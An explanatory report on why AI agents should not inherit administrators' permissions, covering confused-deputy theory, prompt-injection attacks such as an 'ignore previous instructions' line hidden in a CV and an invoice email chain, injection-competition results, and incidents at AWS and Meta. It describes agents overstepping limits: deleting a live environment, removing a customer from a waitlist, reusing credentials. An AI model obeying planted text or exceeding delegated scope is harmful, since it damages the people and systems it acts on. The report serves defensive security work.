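# Separating AI agents from administrator trust, and keeping recovery independent of compromised automation

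## What is a trust boundary, and what does an administrator's account carry with it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act in other systems as well as produce text. Organisations have begun to give agents the work of system administrators, the staff who keep an organisation's computers running. This work includes resetting accounts, changing settings, installing software and repairing servers, and the agent often does it with the permissions of whoever started it. Two branches of computer security are relevant here: access control, which deals with what each person and program may do, and recovery planning, which deals with how an organisation rebuilds its systems after an attack or a bad mistake. The administrator's account matters to both, because an account with enough power to repair every system can often destroy them too, along with the backups.

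Both branches depend on trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line in a system where the system must check requests again because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. The program checks data at this line so that it can cross safely.

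*Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, from Shostack + Friends Blog, says that the word "trust" confuses many learners. It uses "boundary" to cover a place, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. A line on a network diagram may mark only the place, while a locked office door has all three. The same blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* gives the example of User Account Control, the Windows feature that prompts the user before a program gains administrator rights. Microsoft stopped treating it as a boundary before release, after its own engineers showed that they could not defend it, but kept the feature because it still moved ordinary programs away from running with full rights.

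### One administrator's working day

An administrator who manages the laptops and phones of a manufacturer with several thousand staff might start her day by signing in at the company's identity provider. This service signs people and programs in and tells other systems who they are. She types a password and confirms the attempt on her phone. The identity provider also checks whether the company manages her laptop and whether the sign-in comes from a plausible place. This is the first trust boundary she crosses that day, and probably the strictest.

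Once she has passed it, she holds a token, a digitally signed record that her browser presents to other systems so that she does not have to type her password at each one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the two standards behind most such exchanges. OAuth governs authorisation tokens, which carry what the holder may do. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds identity tokens, which carry information about who signed in. A token normally expires, but until then a thief who copies it can use it without the password or the phone, unless the issuer has tied it to one device.

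To the systems that receive her token, the administrator is a principal, meaning any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system", since whatever happens under its name goes on its record. They defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so reading a file and writing to it are separate permissions.

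At nine she opens the management console, a web page that lists every device the company has enrolled. The console verifies her token, looks up her role and shows the actions it allows. She selects all the laptops and orders a security update. The management service queues the command. The next time each laptop connects, it verifies that the command comes from the company's management service, then installs the update. The laptop cannot check who in the company gave the order or whether the order makes sense.

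An administrator can change several thousand machines in a morning without touching any of them because her account belongs to the control plane, the accounts and systems that decide who may do what, such as directory administration and device management. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* puts the applications and data that hold most of a company's value in a data and workload plane, and the IT department's support of them in a management plane. Both planes rely on the central identity system as the basis of control. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* defines the control plane more narrowly than common usage does. It includes identity systems, central access enforcement and network controls, but places company-wide IT management one tier below. In practice the tiers aren't fully separate, because a console that can install software on any laptop can install it on the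 laptop of the person who runs the identity provider.

Microsoft describes a relatively small number of identities that can change access controls and system settings, read sensitive data and switch off protections. In its advice on deploying privileged access, Microsoft notes that an intruder who controls one of these identities can also subvert the identity system and create lasting access.

An administrator can update or erase a laptop from the same console. On 11 March 2026 attackers struck Stryker, a US medical technology company. Published accounts of the incident mention no AI. Attacks that destroy data usually involve malicious software written for the purpose, but an anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a device-management service, to send a remote-wipe command to every connected device. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft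 system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* attributed the wiping of almost 80,000 devices to one compromised Intune administrator account. Those details come from press reports, and official confirmation is more limited. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, confirmed that the attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft environment and urged other organisations to defend against activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software".

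Security staff call the extent of such damage the blast radius. It covers everything an attacker or a faulty agent can change after gaining access to one account or system. For the administrator in the example, that includes every enrolled laptop and phone, and whatever those devices can reach.

### What the company trusts her to do

Her permissions are on record. An auditor can print them out, compare them with her job and remove the ones she does not need. But the company had other reasons for giving her the power to erase its laptops, and no system holds a record of those. It made a set of assumptions about the person who would sit at the keyboard:

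- She can tell an instruction from a piece of text. If a support ticket contains the sentence "delete the finance server", she reads it as something a colleague wrote, and does not take it for an order that she has to carry out.
- She notices an absurd request. An order to wipe every phone in the company on a Tuesday morning would make her stop, even if it came from her manager's address and the console would let her do it.
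- She works at human speed. She makes mistakes one at a time, or one command at a time, and colleagues have some chance of seeing the early damage before she has got through the rest.
- Somebody can phone her. When an alert shows an odd change under her name, the security team can ask what she was doing, and her answer will usually settle it.
- She answers for the result. She has a job, a professional reputation and legal duties, and she knew about all of them when she pressed the button.

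None of these assumptions holds perfectly. Administrators get tired, fall for forged messages and approve things they have not read. The third assumption is already shaky for anyone with a console that reaches thousands of machines. Companies still rely on these assumptions every day, and the problem becomes clear when an administrator's account is stolen. The intruder can issue every command the account allows, without the caution that justified giving the employee those permissions. According to TechRadar, this is roughly what happened in the Stryker attack.

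### What changes when an agent does the work

Programs have held administrative permissions for decades. Like an AI agent, a script that creates accounts every night cannot detect an absurd request, and nobody can phone it. Badly managed scripts are also a security problem. But a person wrote the script's steps in advance, so a reviewer can read them, and the script will carry out only those steps.

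An agent instead works in a loop. The software around the model sends it a task and descriptions of the tools it may use. The model produces text that names a tool and what to do with it, the software runs that tool, and the result goes back to the model as further text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, and nobody fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. Booth and colleagues use this pattern to define the agents they discuss, which gather additional context from other resources as they go, process the results and may act on them. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance published by six cyber security agencies from five countries, adds memory and planning as components and notes that some agents can create further agents for parts of a task.

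An agent reads text from many sources, chooses its own steps and calls tools that change things. Each of these behaviors makes the assumptions about the administrator less likely to hold.

An agent's choice of steps has already caused minor trouble. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described an AI assistant in Australia whose user wanted places in gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got the result they had asked for but had not explicitly approved these steps, and the agent could not undo the removal. A human assistant might also have cheated, but most would have known they were doing it.

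The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical company whose AI agent has write access to the entire file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch on all devices and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group. An administrator would probably question why a colleague from another department wanted records of network traffic deleted, but the agent relies only on its permissions, which allow the deletion.

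Agents also sign in differently from people. Microsoft points out that agents obtain access tokens on every interaction, usually without the signals that accompany a person's sign-in, such as confirmation on a phone, the state of a managed device, and location. A company that relied on these signals to recognise its administrator has less evidence of who is acting. It may still have someone to phone, because Microsoft's identity system for agents requires each agent identity to have an accountable human sponsor. The sponsor can suspend the agent or decide that the organisation no longer needs it, but may well know nothing about a particular change it made.

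The Australian guidance concludes that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents. For now, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Administering the control plane does not qualify, because it is sensitive and not low-risk.

### Prompt injection

The assumption that fails most completely is that an agent can tell an instruction from other text. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A company has a language model score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model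 complies, the candidate has given an order to a system they had no access to, just by submitting a document.

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's text as data so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. As David C explains, a model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between the company's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise its instructions or by labelling outside material as data. David C thinks these measures may never remove the problem altogether, and that designers should treat a model as an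 "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can manipulate into using its authority for them.

In the CV case, the harm is one undeserved interview. An agent with the administrator's token reads support tickets, error logs and web pages, some of which strangers can write to. Their text can then influence commands that other systems accept because the token is valid and the command is authorised. Shostack + Friends Blog counts the lack of a separate identity for non-human actors as a boundary problem. Because the agent has no identity of its own, the console cannot treat its requests differently from the administrator's.

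### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out a list of design principles for protecting information, and three of them apply here almost unchanged.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. An administrator who installs updates does not need permission to erase devices. After the Stryker attack, CISA advised organisations to limit both the actions each administrative role can take and the users and devices it can act on. The principle is harder to apply to agents, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will choose. Booth and colleagues presented this problem as an open question and asked for public comment.

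Separation of privilege means that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, provided that different people hold the keys. CISA's alert recommends a modern version, in which a second administrator must approve sensitive actions such as wiping devices. The protection depends on how independent the two administrators' accounts are. An attacker who controls both accounts, or an agent that can operate both, can request an action and approve it.

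Least common mechanism, the least known of the three principles, is the idea that users should share as little machinery as possible, especially machinery on which everyone depends. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of many people working on one large computer, where a shared component could carry information from one user to another. Independent recovery follows from the same principle. Suppose the manufacturer keeps its backups on a server where staff sign in through the same identity provider that the administrator used. Anyone who takes over the identity provider can then reach both the laptops and the backups. If the identity provider breaks down, the staff who should restore it may be unable to sign in to the server that holds its backup. Making the backups immutable, so that no account can alter or delete them before a set date, protects the copies but does not help staff sign in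 to reach them.

An organisation that gives administrative work to an agent therefore has to decide what authority the agent should hold and what must still work when someone misuses that authority or the agent goes wrong.

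## Why should an AI agent not inherit an administrator's trust?

When an administrator starts an AI agent in her own session, the agent usually works with her token, and so with every permission the token carries. The argument against this arrangement runs as follows:

1. The company gave the administrator her permissions partly because of what it assumed about her judgement, and most of those assumptions fail for an agent.
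2. An agent acts on text, and much of the text it reads comes from people who do not hold her permissions.
3. An agent with her token can use any of her permissions at any step, whoever wrote the text that led to that step.
4. Inheritance therefore exposes all of her permissions to everyone whose text the agent reads.

Here, "exposes" means that such a person can try to use the permissions, whether or not the attempt works. In measurements from 2026, the success rate varied widely between models and settings.

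### Which assumptions carry over

Companies routinely delegate work to people whose minds they cannot inspect. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that delegating to software is worse because people work under contracts, licences, audits and professional duties that took centuries to build, and agents have none of these by default. He acknowledges that people can be unsafe delegates too, since insider threats and groupthink are old problems.

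The responsibility that comes with an administrator's approval carries over only in part to an agent's. When an agent approves a command, a person is responsible only if the company has named one, such as the human sponsor that Microsoft requires, and that person may never have seen the command.

Of the assumptions behind an administrator's trust, the easiest to restore is that work happens at human speed. Dykstra notes that meetings, sign-offs and audits suit the pace of human work, and that agents produce more than these processes can handle. The software around an agent can slow it down, for example by capping the number of devices it may change in an hour, but this sacrifices some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

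An agent's actions may be easier to reconstruct than a person's, because its software can log every tool call, but its explanation of why it acted is less reliable. Dykstra warns that a model's account may be incomplete or have little to do with what produced the action. People also say "I don't know" and escalate when they are unsure, whereas models write with nearly constant fluency whether or not they have good grounds. A confident reply from an agent is therefore poor evidence that it noticed anything odd about an absurd request, although models do refuse some such requests and administrators do approve some.

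Of the abilities that justify trusting an administrator, telling instructions from other text carries over least well to an AI agent. To mislead an administrator, an attacker has to fool a particular person whose employer has trained them to expect deception. But anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can try to steer it. Dykstra thinks this kind of attack takes fewer resources and is less familiar to defenders.

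### Hardy's compiler

Programs with more authority than their users caused trouble long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how customers used the programming language to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

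SYSX also held the company's billing file, BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL. The operating system allowed this because of the compiler's licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. A check for BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and the programmers would have had to revise it for each new one. Hardy concluded that the code had been correct until the staff granted the licence.

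Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but could not specify which one to use. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could open a file with the customer's authority alone, which would have protected BILL. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and permissions for things other than files needed similar treatment. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

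He preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to BILL would have no capability for it to supply.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) named the underlying weakness "ambient authority", which is authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compared it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone judged worthy. An agent with an administrator's token works in much the same way, because its software attaches the whole token to every request without selecting a permission.

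### The formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the problem in terms of a user U and a deputy D. A permission is a pair (o, r), made up of an operation o, such as writing, and a resource r, such as a file. Priv(U) is the set of permissions the user holds, and Priv(D) is the set the deputy holds. A confused deputy occurs when, for some pair (o, r):

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the permission;
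2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. D carries out o on r as a consequence of that request.

In Hardy's story, U is the customer, D is the compiler, o is writing and r is BILL.

Gallo lets Priv(U) include what a user is entitled to cause as well as what the user may do directly. Otherwise, the definition would cover even the writes to STAT that customers caused by running the compiler, which Tymshare intended but customers had no permission to make themselves. Customers were entitled to cause an entry in STAT but not the loss of BILL. The definition therefore works only once somebody has decided what each party may cause, and a company whose agent reads strangers' documents has to decide that for the strangers too.

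An AI agent with a valid token can still act as a confused deputy, which is a program that uses a permission it got from one source to carry out a request from someone who lacks that permission. Gallo proves that a system allows this if it checks only whether a program possesses a permission and lets the program apply any permission it possesses to any request. The check succeeds because the program does have the permission. Tying a token to one device stops a thief from using a copy, but it doesn't prevent this misuse, because the agent is the token's rightful holder.

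Gallo proposes a rule that authority can shrink but never grow as work passes from step to step. If C₀ is the authority selected at the start and Cᵢ the authority at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. The rule is sensible, but the protection it gives depends on C₀. If C₀ contains all of an administrator's permissions, a malicious email can get the agent to run any command the administrator could, without breaking the rule.

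### What changes when the deputy is an agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies three differences from Hardy's classic case. The agent's decision depends on wording and partly on chance. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives as content in a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's customer typed it directly into the compiler.

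Because requests can hide in content, many more people can be U. Hardy's customer had to have an account at Tymshare and run the compiler, but someone who writes to an inbox that an agent reads needs no account and no direct contact with the agent. For the administrator's agent at the manufacturer, U could be any employee who can file a ticket, anyone whose input can end up in an error message, or the author of any page the agent opens. Each of them could try to get the agent to run any command her console offers, including the one that erases laptops.

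Choosing which authority to use for an action is also much harder for an agent than for the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of its code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. An agent has no such separate lines, so its software would have to know which piece of text determined the action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an open research problem. Existing methods give only a coarse approximation.

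### An invoice, hop by hop

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the failure with a constructed example. A user works with an orchestrator, an agent that plans a task and hands parts of it to sub-agents.

1. The user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The task needs only reading, but so far this limit exists only in the wording of the request.
2. The orchestrator opens a message that contains text from an untrusted sender. It is still only reading.
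3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or starting a payment. Nothing has happened yet, and an orchestrator that ignored the text would remain within the limit.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. This is where the limit is lost.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the order.
6. The service at the end of the chain verifies the caller. It cannot tell that an email led the orchestrator beyond what the user had delegated.

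The limit is lost at step 4 because nobody had recorded it in a form the next program could check. Surapani and colleagues note that ordinary token permissions, such as "files.read", do not record a task's purpose, the documents it concerns or when it ends. If the orchestrator had passed on a read-only credential, the payment would have failed whatever the email contained. Delegation can supply such a credential by giving an agent a limited part of a person's authority under the agent's own identity.

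With full inheritance, the example takes fewer steps. If the user can make payments and the orchestrator holds all of the user's permissions, the credential allows payments from step 1. The orchestrator can pay without a sub-agent, so there is no handover at which a second program might have detected that something was missing.

### Two ways to draw the line

Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy more narrowly. They represent permissions as a graph in which a link from a person or program to a resource means access is allowed. The failure occurs when the user has no link to a resource, the agent has one, and the agent uses it on the user's behalf. In their example, a signed-in employee who is not allowed to open the HR database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries, and the agent complies because it has access to the database.

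They treat prompt injection through outside material as a different failure, in which the instruction comes from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Surapani and colleagues count such an injection as a variant of the confused deputy. The choice of definition affects the argument about inheritance. Under the narrower definition, an agent with exactly its user's permissions can never be a confused deputy, because it has no link that the user lacks. Under Gallo's definition, it still can be one, with the email's author as U.

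It can also be hard to decide whether an action "serves the task." Siu and colleagues accept outside instructions that help with the task, so their cooking assistant should follow a stranger's recipe when it says to bake at 350°F. They call it a violation when a recipe page tells the assistant which payment card to use, but their own formula would allow this, because paying by card serves the purpose of buying ingredients. An agent that handles support tickets would face this ambiguity constantly, since a ticket asking for a password reset serves the agent's task equally well whether an employee or an impostor wrote it.

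### Manipulation, error and overreach

An agent can also do damage without an outsider's help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that language models are unreliable that differ from human failings. Models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and frequently misstate their confidence. If an agent sends an update to the wrong group of laptops for one of these reasons, that is a mistake rather than a case of a confused deputy, because the administrator had the permission and asked for the work. An agent that inherits the administrator's access can make that mistake on several thousand laptops, while a credential that covers only twenty test laptops limits the damage to those twenty.

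An agent may also pursue its task past the limits its user had in mind. Siu and colleagues use the term "task drift" for an assistant that has to order ingredients and also buys a skillet because the recipe recommends one. In another of their examples, an assistant stays on its task of suggesting recipes but searches the user's medical records, which it has permission to open, for dietary restrictions. The Australian assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list did something similar in practice. Each of these actions would have failed if the agent had lacked the necessary permission, however good its reasons seemed, and an agent that inherits an administrator's rights lacks fewer permissions.

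Training contributes to overreach. Surapani and colleagues point out that developers train agents on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and a system can learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. They conclude that an agent's own objective does not reliably show what its user authorised, and that the check on authority belongs outside the model. Siu and colleagues reserve the term "agentic misalignment" for a more extreme case, in which the agent sets itself a new objective, such as avoiding shutdown.

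Whether an agent was manipulated, made a mistake or overreached, the log may show only valid commands from a valid account. If the agent uses an administrator's account, investigators must also rule out the administrator as the source of the commands. Agents acting with the authority of staff have already been involved in incidents at Amazon and Meta. An agent can also retain access after the task that required it ends. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging and uses them four days later for an unrelated check. Tests that clear the agent's memory between tasks would miss this.

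### "An agent is only a tool, and its user is responsible"

This objection is right about accountability. Surapani and colleagues also want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, and blaming the agent is not an acceptable answer to a customer who has lost data. The objection also holds for a script with fixed steps, or for an agent whose every command the administrator reads before it runs.

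Holding users responsible for what an agent does leaves open which permissions the agent should have. A delivery company can hold its drivers responsible for accidents and still limit the speed of its vans. An agent that reads email can also be directed by people other than its user, through the messages they send. When Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file BILL, the company could have blamed the customer who typed the file's name, but Hardy traced the fault to the licence that staff had granted the compiler. Similarly, much of the responsibility for an agent belongs to whoever decided to run it with an administrator's permissions, who may not be the person who started it.

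### "Inheriting a user's document rights reuses rules that already work"

This objection largely succeeds when it comes to reading documents. A company has usually spent years deciding who may open which folder. If an agent that answers employees' questions has wide permissions of its own, it can become the deputy in the salary example. If it can open only what the person asking can open, it cannot reveal the salaries. Siu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, faulting the agent for using its own elevated permissions instead of the user's.

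The existing rules were written for people, though, who open documents for a reason and mostly keep what they read to themselves. A user may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email. An agent with both permissions can read the file and then email its contents because a document contained instructions to do so, and neither step breaks a rule. Agents also combine sources quickly. Surapani and colleagues mention an assistant that works out personal relationships from a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, even though no single source disclosed them.

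The case for inheritance weakens further as the permissions grow. Surapani and colleagues would let an agent use a user's authority for low-risk reading, with narrowly scoped tokens and logs. They would have the server check each medium-risk operation, and would require a person to give fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. An administrator's work consists largely of these last actions, so most of it would need that approval.

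### "Better models will resist manipulation"

The objection with the most data behind it is that an agent may follow instructions planted by an attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

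Participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not a real-world attack rate. The figures are also no longer the newest, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

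Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, against 3.77 per cent of those hidden in outside content. The two tests differ, but hidden content is the more relevant risk for an agent that reads tickets and logs.

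These percentages depend heavily on the test. In the competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, rising to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The much lower measured figure suggests that the model resists some attacks however often the attacker tries, although repeated attempts still raise the overall chance of success.

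A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent at a rate of about 31 per cent before safeguards engaged. Some of the protection therefore comes from software around the model, which a company may not get if it runs the same model in its own software.

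Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the 2.0 per cent from the general test held in practice, an attacker who filed fifteen malicious tickets at each of fifty companies could expect to get through at one of them. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that can only read a product catalogue, but probably not for one that can erase every laptop in the company.

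The objection therefore justifies using the most resistant model available and letting it inherit modest permissions where a failure would be easy to repair. Surapani and colleagues consider resistance trained into the model a useful first filter but would not rely on it alone, because it does not work every time, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record that a policy allowed the action. Injection tests also do not measure honest mistakes or overreach. An agent that ignored every injected instruction could still misread the administrator's own request and act on that mistake with all of her permissions.

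## What happened when AI agents acted with the authority of staff?

In December 2025, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, reportedly deleted part of a live system using permissions it had inherited from the engineer who started it. In the spring of 2026, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to help them take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had given the assistant powers over accounts that the people chatting with it did not have. Both companies blamed ordinary software or settings rather than the AI.

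### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS introduced in July 2025 and that its own engineers use. In mid-December, engineers let it make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported what followed, citing four people familiar with the matter.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the application runs on. Such a change normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it. Service was then interrupted for 13 hours for customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions.

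The agent's plan was understandable. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment, because nobody depends on it and rebuilding clears whatever was wrong with it. On a live system, the same commands take the service down until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon replied the next day, attributing the interruption to user error and a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job). It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless its user configures it otherwise. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had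 deleted the environment.

The two sides also disagree about a second, earlier outage. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees said Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding assistant, was involved in it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon said more narrowly that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both answers could be accurate if something failed elsewhere in the company, but neither explains what happened.

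### Why both accounts of the outage can be true

Amazon's explanation covers why the system allowed the change, while the Financial Times's sources describe who, or what, chose to make it. An outage of this kind requires both the permission and the decision. When an agent inherits its operator's permissions, it also inherits any error in them. The spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but it was probably both if the agent was running under the engineer's role.

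A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage, because neither the agent nor the engineer could have made the deletion. A separate credential for the agent, without that permission, would have stopped the agent even if the engineer's role had stayed too broad. A second approver might have stopped it, assuming that person read the plan. It is less clear whether an engineer working alone would have avoided the outage, since engineers also delete things they shouldn't.

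Amazon is therefore right that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool or manual action" (quoted in The Decoder). The company also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. That is a much stronger claim, because it implies that an agent was no more likely to delete the environment than a person with the same role. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public rebuttal contains no figures. Testing the claim would require knowing how many changes agents and engineers each made under similar roles, and how many went wrong.

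An engineer may go years without using a permission that nobody expected them to have, because they don't know about it or would never think of using it on a live system. But an agent searching for a way to finish its task may try whatever its role allows. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

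Afterwards, AWS required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and gave staff more training. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only after the incident fits poorly with the claim of user error. That seems too strong, because a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's.

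A later dispute at Amazon was about an agent's advice, and there is no sign that an agent acted on a live system. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

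If Amazon's account is right, removing the agent's permissions would have prevented nothing, because the engineer made the change with their own authority. Amazon also conceded, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". That blast radius is a problem whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

### Meta's assistant and the Instagram takeovers

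Meta's AI support assistant had more authority than its users from the start. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, the company rolled it out in March 2026 to "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets, which human support agents had previously handled. SecurityWeek reported that the assistant had access to account management systems to relink email addresses, reset passwords and verify owners. It had to serve people who had not yet proved who they were, because someone locked out of an account cannot sign in.

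Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives the company's account of the failure. In outline, it went like this:

1. A person asked the assistant for help with an Instagram account and gave an email address for the password reset link.
2. The system should have compared that address with the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, it did not do this properly.
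3. The system sent the link to the new address, although it had no connection to the account.
4. The person set a new password and could sign in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

Press reports describe the third step slightly differently. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on a video in which the assistant first linked the attacker's address to the account and then sent a code there. In both versions, the check that the account belonged to the person asking was missing or broken.

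The attackers took over accounts with well-known owners, including the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Someone also defaced the dormant account of the Obama White House, but The Next Web reports that Meta disputed that they used this method. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Anyone who got in may have been able to see private messages, contact details and dates of birth, although Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

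### How many accounts, and for how long

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The listing does not show whether the total covers only the United States.

this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, but Meta's explanation of the count points the other way. The company counted accounts whose password the tool had reset, which lacked two-factor authentication, and which an unauthorised person had likely accessed. Some of those people may have been the real owners, using the tool as intended. Meta therefore called its figure of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound, and SecurityWeek reports the same caveat for the total of 20,225.

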